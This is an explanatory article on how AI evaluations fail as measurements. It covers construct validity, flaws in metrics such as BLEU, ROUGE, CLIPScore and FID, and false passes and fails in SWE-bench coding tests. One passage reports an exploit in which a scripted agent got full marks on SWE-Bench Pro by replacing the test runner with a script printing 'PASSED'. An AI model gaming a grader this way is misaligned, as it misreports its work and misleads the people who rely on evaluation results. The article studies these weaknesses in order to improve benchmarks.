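# Measurement failure in AI evaluation: when benchmark scores, annotator agreement and real-world reliability diverge

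## What does it mean for an AI evaluation to fail as a measurement?

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does something, such as answering medical questions, writing software or refusing dangerous requests. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between products.

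An evaluation fails as a measurement when its result does not support the conclusion that people draw from it. This can happen even when the score is calculated correctly, and whether the system is good or bad. The quality that evaluators want to measure, such as coding ability or factual accuracy, is called the construct. Evaluators cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from things they can count, and each inference can introduce error.

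### One tool, from construct to claim

Suppose a health service is considering a tool that summarizes new medical papers for family doctors. The service's evaluators choose a construct to measure, "summary quality". They gather a task set of 200 papers, each with a summary by a human editor, and choose a metric, the rule that turns outputs into a number. They run the tool, get a score, and declare the tool ready to use.

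An evaluation can fail as early as the choice of construct, the quality it is meant to measure. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, point out that a biomedical researcher reading about mRNA vaccines wants the methods and statistics, while a family doctor wants the clinical implications and contraindications. The same summary can serve one and fail the other. Evaluators who never decide whose needs count cannot later tell whether their score was right.

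The 200 papers in the task set are meant to represent every paper the doctors will give the tool, but they do so poorly if they all come from one well-edited journal. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

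An evaluation can also fail because of its metric. Many evaluators of summaries use ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. Cachola and colleagues had a language model pad summaries into longer prose without adding information. ROUGE fell steadily as the padding grew, though a metric that tracked content should have stayed level. It also fell when they appended sentences from unrelated documents, as it should. They then asked 20 people to pose questions from their own work and choose between competing summaries, for 420 comparisons in all. No family of metrics agreed with the readers' choices much beyond chance. A fairer test would probably have shown more agreement, since the overlap metrics had only a string of paper titles as their reference, and the AI judges (language models that grade other systems' outputs) were well behind the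 best of 2026.

The score depends partly on chance. If the metric is a simple pass or fail and the tool passes 80% of 200 summaries, sampling alone gives that figure a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, so a rival at 83% may be no better. The score can also change when the same tool is run again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This effect is strong in AI agents, which use tools to work through many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that runs of one agent on one task often diverge within the first few percent of their text and end in quite different strategies. If each version is run only once, an improvement from 31% to 33% could be due to chance.

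The largest inference is from the score to the claim that the tool is "ready to use". That claim is about doctors and patients, and it implies, for instance, that nobody will overlook a contraindication because the summary left it out. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) proposes that evaluators start with the claim, decide whether it concerns a construct or a criterion (an outcome one can check, such as whether the doctor got the dose right), and state it explicitly before looking for evidence. A high ROUGE score supports the claim that the tool's wording resembles an editor's, but it doesn't measure whether doctors get doses right.

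### Repeatable is not the same as right

Measurement reliability is how consistently repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is how well the measurement supports the claim that people draw from it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use two borrowed questions for these properties, asking whether the measurement can be repeated and whether it is right.

A miscalibrated bathroom scale shows why the first property does not bring the second. Say the scale reads 2 kg heavy. A man who weighs 70 kg steps on it four times and sees 72.0, 72.1, 71.9 and 72.0. Its measurement reliability is superb, and every reading is wrong. In symbols, the *n*th reading is

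reading*ₙ* = *w* + *b* + *eₙ*

where *w* is his true weight, *b* is the fault of the scale and *eₙ* is a small jitter, different each time and centred on zero. The jitter is random error, and it averages out: with *N* independent readings its contribution to the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The fault *b* is systematic error. However many readings he takes, the mean settles at *w* + *b*.

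JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of metrology, makes the same distinction. It defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, equal to total error minus systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judges, treats random error as a problem of measurement reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

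A scale that adds 2 kg to everyone's weight can still rank people correctly. An error does more harm when it varies with what is being measured. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would not correct the comparison between men and women. Benchmarks can have the same problem. A metric that rewards long answers favours wordy systems, and a larger test set makes the wrong ranking look more reliable without correcting it.

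System reliability is how consistently an AI system does its task correctly in use, which is different from measurement reliability. Engineers usually mean system reliability when they call a product reliable, and NIST adopts a similar definition from an international standard, that of performing as required, without failure, over a stated time and under stated conditions. An evaluator can measure an erratic system very repeatably by running it often enough to pin down its average, but the average hides the erratic behaviour. In NIST's statistical work, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies, but their results on any given question were more consistent in the first task. A system's inconsistency does affect the measurement when an evaluator runs the system only once, because it enters the score as random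 error.

### Three divergences

People judge AI systems by automatic scores, by labels from annotators (anyone who labels or rates items), and by performance in use, meaning results with real users, work and conditions. These sources can disagree in three places, and in each the error can go in either direction.

A score can diverge from visible quality, the quality that a competent person would see on reading the output. The grader, which can be a formula, a test suite, a person or a model, decides whether an output passes. A false pass is a bad output that the grader accepts, such as a summary that shares most of its words with the editor's but drops a "not". A false fail is a good output that the grader rejects. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found something close to a false fail when they compared their rankings of models with those of an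 earlier large study, HELM. On four benchmarks that required free-text answers to match a label exactly, the mean correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, against 0.74 on the ten others. They attribute this to output formatting, which differed because HELM had shown models worked examples and they had not.

Annotators can agree on a wrong label because they all misread the concept in the same way, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. Evaluators still often treat agreement as a sign of quality, and they have coefficients to express how far it exceeds chance. Low agreement, meanwhile, need not mean bad labels. Cachola and colleagues chose not to use agreement between readers as a quality check, reasoning that a nurse and a materials scientist ought to disagree about which summary serves them.

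Benchmark scores can also diverge from performance in use. A system may score highest on a benchmark and then disappoint in practice because the real documents are longer, messier or about other things. A benchmark can also understate performance if it withholds tools, retries or clarification that users may have. The summarising tool, for example, gets one attempt at each paper in the test, whereas a doctor who finds the summary thin can ask a follow-up question.

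### From psychological tests to language models

Psychologists faced these problems first, because traits such as anxiety and intelligence, like "reasoning" in a machine, are hard to observe. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. In their terms, testers establish content validity by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. They need to establish construct validity when neither a universe of items nor an outside criterion fully defines the quality being measured.

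Their example is a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The correlation describes how well X predicts sweating without further interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, it could instead measure something else, such as academic ambition, and the psychologist has to look for evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations. If X were unrelated to social class and vocational aims, the ambition explanation would be less plausible.

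Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into a procedure. They defined reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ways. They added that a test can fail by correlating too well with tests of something else. Their classic case was a social intelligence test whose validity R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a mental alertness test that used a similar task.

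In a 2021 conference paper, Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition into computer science. They divided construct validity into seven aspects, ranging from whether the measurements look plausible to what happens when people act on them, and argued that validity is always a matter of degree. One of their examples is US software that selected patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a stand-in. Black and white patients with comparable needs had incurred very different costs, so the software could have predicted costs perfectly and still selected the wrong people. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

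### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review of how far the designers of language-model benchmarks attend to these issues. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, starting in 2018 or 2020, depending on the conference, and ending in 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these for relevance and left 522, which 29 experts read and narrowed to 445. The experts then coded each paper for its definition of the construct, choice of tasks, scoring method and justification of its claims.

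Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, so for the rest, readers cannot tell whether a lead is due to chance. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

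The paper gives two different figures for how many benchmarks use convenience samples, meaning task items taken from whatever data was available. In its results, 12.3% of benchmarks use them exclusively and "another 27.0%" use them in part, which would total 39.3%, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the total. The practice is common by either count, and Bean and colleagues show how it can mislead. If a benchmark is built from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, its problems use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on it would not predict success with larger numbers.

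The percentages are uncertain because most papers had one primary reviewer, and agreement beyond chance on the 46 papers that two people coded was moderate, averaging 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. More importantly, it records only what papers report, and neither a missing definition nor an impeccable methods section shows whether a benchmark ranks systems correctly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide in January 2026, still described consistent practices for valid evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

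Desai and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. If two benchmarks measure the same construct, they should rank models in much the same order. Safety benchmarks that shared a concept often did not. Benchmarks of reasoning and of knowledge had the opposite problem, correlating across the two concepts about as strongly as within each. A shared answer and scoring format predicted how closely two benchmarks would correlate about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

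Sound benchmarks could produce some of this pattern. A concept like bias may have several parts that need not vary together, and a general ability that raises a model's score on every test would make reasoning and knowledge scores correlate. Individual cases are harder to explain this way. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its items describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can fail them through prejudice or poor reasoning. In recent commercial model releases, developers often report this score as their only measure of bias.

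## How can an automatic score stay high when the output is plainly flawed?

Most automatic metrics for text and images measure how closely an output resembles a reference written by a person, the prompt, or a collection of real examples. A flaw lowers the score only as much as it reduces that resemblance, which can be very little. For example, one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while the rest still matches the reference. Unit tests, which grade code by running it, and AI judges work differently and fail in their own ways.

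### Word overlap: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU came out of machine translation, where human evaluation could take weeks or months. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, wanted developers to be able to check the effect of each day's changes. Their metric counts how many of the output's words also appear in one or more reference translations, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It caps each count at the number of times the word or sequence occurs in any single reference. Without the cap, the output "the the the the the the the" would match "The cat is on the mat" on seven words out of seven. With it, the figure is two out of seven. BLEU then combines the four proportions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, in a geometric mean:

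BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

If the output is shorter than the reference, the brevity penalty *BP* is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the reference length and *c* is the output length. Otherwise, *BP* is 1.

*ROUGE* (2004) applied the same idea to summaries, with a family of measures for different kinds of overlap. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the summary.

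Suppose the reference is "The court upheld the ban on 12 May". One system writes "The court lifted the ban on 12 May", which is false, and another writes "Judges let the prohibition dated 12 May stand", which is true. All three sentences have eight words, so the brevity penalty does not apply and the first column below is also the ROUGE-1 score.

| Output | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
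|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The court lifted the ban on 12 May" (false) | 7/8 = 0.875 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |
| "Judges let the prohibition dated 12 May stand" (true) | 3/8 = 0.375 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

If an evaluator set the pass mark at 0.5, both metrics would produce one false pass and one false fail.

Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU could misjudge single sentences like this. They intended it for averages over a whole test set, and expected unlucky paraphrases to cancel out when every system is compared with the same references from several translators. That is reasonable for the second example, but averaging does not help with the first, because the error lowers the score by only one word's worth however serious it is.

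In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) calculated how many bad sentences can get the same BLEU score as a passable one. They took an 18-token translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami, ten of whose word pairs matched the references. Cutting the sentence at every pair that does not match leaves eight fragments, which can be arranged in any of 8! = 40,320 orders without losing a match. One of those orders begins "which will he was , when taken". Words that matched nothing could also be replaced with any others without lowering the score, and the paper suggests "black" and "helicopters".

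Real systems produced milder cases. In a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, one translation garbled a sentence about an Iranian minister's boycott of a conference, while another conveyed it correctly, using "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott". The garbled translation matched 27 single words and the correct one matched 24. Human raters scored the garbled translation 2 or 3 out of 5 and the correct one 4 or 5.

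### Embedding similarity: BERTScore and CLIPScore

BERTScore was an attempt to score paraphrases fairly. It uses BERT, a language model that turns each word (or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding text. The metric matches each reference word with the most similar output word, measuring similarity as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and averages those similarities. It then does the same for each output word and combines the two averages.

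"Prohibition" now earns credit for being close to "ban". But "lifted" is also fairly close to "upheld", because the model learned its embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, and courts both lift and uphold bans. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, that sentences with opposite meanings, such as those with and without a "not", may get similar representations. Averaging makes the problem worse. Even if "lifted" and "upheld" had a similarity of only 0.5, the false sentence would average 0.94 if the seven other words matched perfectly.

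CLIPScore applies the same principle to pictures. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. The score is 2.5 times the cosine between the two embeddings, with negative values set to zero. It needs no reference caption, so evaluators use it both for captions and for images generated from a prompt. But each embedding has to represent a whole picture or a whole text, and it tends to lose the relations between things. For the prompt "a dog chasing a man", an image of a man chasing a dog can score nearly as well as a correct image. A hand with six fingers may barely affect the score, because the prompt does not mention fingers.

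### Distance between distributions: FID

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, gives no score to any individual image. Evaluators pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-classification network, and record its internal features for each image. They then compare the mean (*μ*) and covariance (*Σ*) of the features in the real set (*r*) and the generated set (*g*):

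FID = ‖*μ_r* − *μ_g*‖² + Tr(*Σ_r* + *Σ_g* − 2(*Σ_r* *Σ_g*)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Several flaws follow from the FID formula. It doesn't include the prompts, so shuffling the generated images at random among the prompts would leave the score unchanged. A system that merely reproduced the real images would get a perfect score of zero. Rare but severe defects also barely change the score. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and a defect shifts it by 3. If every generated image has the defect, the distance is 9. If one in a hundred has it, the distance is about 0.003, roughly 3,000 times smaller, although a user who gets a defective image still sees the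 defect in full.

### How researchers validate a metric

Researchers usually justify a metric by showing that it correlates with human ratings. They can measure the correlation across single outputs or across whole systems, using each system's average score and average rating. System-level correlations tend to be much higher because noise from individual sentences averages out.

Papineni and colleagues first tested BLEU at system level, on three commercial translation programs and two human translators. Twenty people rated the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU ranked the five translators in the same order as the raters did, but five is a small sample, and the gap between the machines and the humans was wide, with the best program scoring 0.09 on BLEU and the weaker human 0.19.

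Systems that score far from the rest have a large effect on the correlation between a metric and human ratings. If people give four good systems 70, 71, 72 and 73 points and a metric gives them 31, 29, 29 and 31, the correlation is zero and the metric is useless for choosing among them. Adding a very bad system, with a human rating of 40 and a metric score of 15, raises the correlation to 0.99, even though the metric still only separates the bad system from the good ones, which people could easily do without it.

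*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) used real data to show how much outlying systems can change a metric's correlation with human ratings. For English-to-Kazakh translation, BLEU's correlation was 0.85 with outliers included and 0.58 without them. For English-to-German, every metric tested had a correlation above 0.97 when the most extreme outlier was included, which made good and mediocre metrics look alike. Removing an outlier raises the correlation when the metric wrongly gave that system a high score, as most metrics did for Gujarati-to-English.

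Callison-Burch and colleagues found that the entry people ranked first in the 2005 NIST evaluation came sixth under BLEU. English speakers had helped to produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, and their wording matched the reference translations less often than its quality would suggest. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in how much of the meaning the seven entries conveyed, but 87% when that entry was excluded. The remaining six were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU.

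A metric's good correlation with human judgement on one task is also weak evidence that it will correlate well on another. Oliva and colleagues collect conflicting results for ROUGE. Rankel and colleagues found in 2013 that ROUGE-1 was the worst variant on a set of news summaries and that ROUGE-4, which counts four-word sequences, was the best. Peyrard and colleagues found in 2017 that ROUGE-1 was the best on a different dataset. An evaluator who picks a variant because it "correlates with human judgement" needs to check which texts and which readers that correlation was based on.

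### Recent evidence

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, took 48 existing metrics and, for each of five tasks, selected the one that agreed best with people on a validation sample. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of outputs that the metric and people ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. The selected metrics reached 0.33 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers, 0.25 for simplified sentences and 0.07 for travel plans. Ignoring ties, 0.33 means the metric agreed with people on about two pairs in three, and 0.07 is barely better than chance. The figure for travel plans is rough because the data had only 72 items.

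A much larger rating exercise is harder to interpret. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 volunteers each put 62 open-ended questions to ten AI systems. They rated every answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to an expert's reference answer, producing 29,140 ratings. The study converted each rating *R* into a "deviation" of (5 − *R*)/4. The average deviation was 47% for Claude and about 80% for ChatGPT, but their scores on a composite of automatic similarity measures differed by only 1.2 points.

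The paper gives different figures for how well the automatic measures tracked the raters. The composite's correlation with deviation is 0.13, while the highest correlation is 0.22 in the detailed results and 0.31 in the supplement. Even a correlation of 0.31 would account for less than a tenth of the variation. The direction is also unclear, because the reported correlations are positive, which would mean that answers closer to the reference got worse ratings, but a regression elsewhere in the paper implies the opposite. The supplement mentions BLEU and ROUGE, but the results cover other measures, such as embedding similarity and general word overlap.

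The human ratings are also open to doubt. Eight of the ten systems averaged below 2 out of 5, even though the questions included mathematics and coding, where these systems are generally strong. Each question had a single reference answer, and Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer with a different structure or emphasis could get a low rating. The study is therefore decent evidence that the similarity measures and the raters disagreed, but it offers little evidence about which was right. Averaged over all the questions, embedding similarity did agree with the raters in ranking Claude first and Gemini second, though Gemini's embedding similarity score was only 0.002 above third place.

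Creative writing is harder to score with a formula. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared seven automatic metrics with ratings from 115 readers. The readers rated 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models on 11 qualities, including surprise, originality and overall creativity. Most correlations between the metrics and the ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which was designed to measure creativity, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings.

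The index measures the share of a text's words that do not belong to any sequence of five or more words found in a huge collection of web pages, so a string of random words would score extremely well. The highest correlation between any of the seven metrics and the readers' ratings was 0.29, between a measure of how repetitive a story's grammar was and how elaborate readers found the story.

These correlations probably understate somewhat how well the metrics match readers' judgements. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, and noise in the ratings pulls any correlation towards zero. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlated at 0.2, say, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.18. Most readers were also native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian, while the metrics appear to have used the English text. Still, even with this much noise, a metric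 good enough to replace readers would have shown a higher correlation.

### When a cheap metric is good enough

The case for these metrics rests on comparing like with like. Write each system's score as its true quality *q* plus a bias *b* that depends on its style, such as how long its answers are and how closely its vocabulary follows the references. The difference between systems A and B is then

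score_A − score_B = (*q*_A − *q*_B) + (*b*_A − *b*_B)

If A and B write in much the same way, the biases nearly cancel, and even a crude metric can show which is better. The six similar systems in the NIST evaluation fit this pattern. The biases did not cancel when Callison-Burch and colleagues compared statistical translation systems with Systran, which used hand-written rules. They trained one statistical system on a sixty-fourth of the data, which lowered its BLEU score to only slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran was far better than its score implied. The researchers advised using BLEU to track broad changes in one system or to compare systems of the same kind, but not to compare systems built on different principles.

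Regression testing, in which developers check that a new version has not broken something, is the clearest example of the first use. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that the trend matters more here than the absolute score. If a model loses 20 points on a benchmark after a change to its training data, something has probably gone wrong, whatever the benchmark measures. Simple automatic metrics are also useful for detecting large differences in quality. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Novikova and colleagues in which word-overlap metrics were reasonably good at identifying poor systems but did not reliably distinguish medium-quality outputs from good ones.

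The defence is weaker when buyers choose between two strong systems with different styles, as many now do. It can fail even for two versions of one system if an update changes how the system writes. In the padding experiment by Cachola and colleagues, for example, ROUGE fell as summaries grew longer, although the information in them stayed the same.

A steady score also doesn't show that an update is safe. Suppose a new version of the court summarizer starts writing "lifted" for "upheld" in one of every hundred summaries. Each of those summaries loses 0.125 on ROUGE-1, so the average falls by 0.00125, which a developer would dismiss as noise.

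## Why does code that passes the tests still get rejected, and correct code fail them?

Evaluators can run code to see whether it works, which they can't do with a summary or a story. A unit test feeds a known input to part of a program and checks the result. Two correct programs can both pass even if they look completely different, and a single wrong word can make a program fail. But a test checks only what its author thought of, and sometimes it checks details that don't matter. Researchers have studied both problems most closely in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that AI developers have widely used to report coding ability.

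### How a past fix becomes a graded task

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Typically, a user reports a bug in an open-source project in a post called an issue. Someone then submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, often with new tests that confirm the fix works. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it.

To turn this history into a task, the benchmark's designers give an AI system the code from just before the merge and the text of the issue, and ask for a patch, meaning a set of edits. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the two sets of hidden tests that then grade the patch. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch. A patch has to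 pass every test in both sets.

The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A later, harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and its fixes often span several files.

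SWE-bench reuses tests that developers wrote to confirm that a particular fix worked. The maintainers could also read the code for anything the tests missed. In SWE-bench nobody reads the code, so the tests alone have to accept every good fix and reject every bad one.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. A date-entry form crashed when a request contained a very large year, and the issue asked only for the crash to stop. The hidden test, however, requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably stop the crash by returning the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

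### Bugs that the tests miss

False passes are common too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked for them by generating new tests that expose differences between an AI patch and the human fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 68 of the 877 passing patches (8%) failed when the researchers ran more of the developers' own tests. Those patches had passed because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Of the 877, 260 (30%) behaved differently from the human fix in at least one situation.

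A patch that behaves differently can still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the differences by hand and judged 22 patches wrong and 4 right, but could not settle the other 51. If that sample is typical of the 260, at least 8% of all the passing patches were wrong, and as many as 28% if every unsettled case was wrong. More than a third of the clearly wrong patches went wrong because they included changes beyond the human fix.

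*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, which writes tests for code that the original tests never exercise, then creates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to catch them. Aggarwal and Hu report that these stronger tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Some of those rejections may be mistakes. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) points out that the new tests derive from the official fix, so they may require behaviour that the issue never specified. The SWE-ABS researchers had to repair this kind of problem in 53 of the 500 tasks.

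A patch can even pass without changing the faulty code. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the original SWE-Bench Pro software graded each patch in the same computing environment where the agent had worked. They scripted an agent that got full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", without editing any source code.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

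In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how many patches that pass the tests would be accepted by a real project. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

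METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, and the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, much as they would at work. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written it. METR made things slightly easier for the AI systems by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests.

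Maintainers' judgments are noisy, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

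Those two gaps imply that the maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with two in three human patches. The human figure comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR did not carry through its calculations. The difference between the two rates is still about four times that standard error. A more serious concern is that maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and exaggerated the gap.

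The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some did not properly fix the bug, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. How often each reason came up varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches did not properly fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly by writing cleaner code. GPT-5 was noticeably worse than the Anthropic models on code quality.

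A badly written patch that fixes the bug is a false pass only if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a system can do a contributor's job, rather than just whether it can fix bugs. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place is a false pass in either case.

METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, this could be chance. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the difference was in the opposite direction. METR treats these results as weak evidence that the gap is growing, which seems right.

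The size of the gap also needs careful interpretation, because each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work and resubmit it. METR says it isn't claiming the models were incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

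### Newer models and real pull requests

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with 2026 models. The closest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) had more than 20 maintainers design tasks from their own projects and list what a patch would need for them to merge it. A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

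One task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, that handles every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line will go to the new destination. Under the maintainers' criteria, this is a reason to reject the patch.

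Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria, on which the top scores were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's because they are weighted scores rather than acceptance rates, and the tasks are harder. AI models also grade some of the criteria, and Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the results suggest that the problem METR found hasn't gone away.

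Real projects accept more AI code than METR's maintainers did. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted on GitHub and found that maintainers had merged 71%. A higher rate is to be expected there, because agents can respond to comments and people can choose which jobs to give them and which results to submit. The rate varied a lot between agents, and GitHub Copilot's was only 43%.

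A merge doesn't prove that the code is good, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 merged patches that agents claimed made a program faster, and found that only 18 clearly did.

### OpenAI's two audits

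OpenAI looked for the opposite error, good patches that the tests reject. By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, so it had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

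OpenAI published the results on February 23, 2026. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required details of how the fix was written. One task, for example, is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the human fix created but the issue never mentions, so a patch without a function of that name fails immediately.

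In another 18.8% the tests were too wide, checking for things the task had not asked for. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three although the task describes only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws. OpenAI says in its summary that at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that reject correct code. That figure is slightly too high, because the tasks with narrow or wide tests in its own breakdown add up to 54.3%.

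OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. A day later, the LessWrong forum post *swe bench pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random Pro tasks. In many, the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one, the tests required a bug. The project's "is not one of" operator wrongly did the same as "is one of", and the benchmark had copied tests from before anyone noticed, so a system that wrote the operator correctly would fail.

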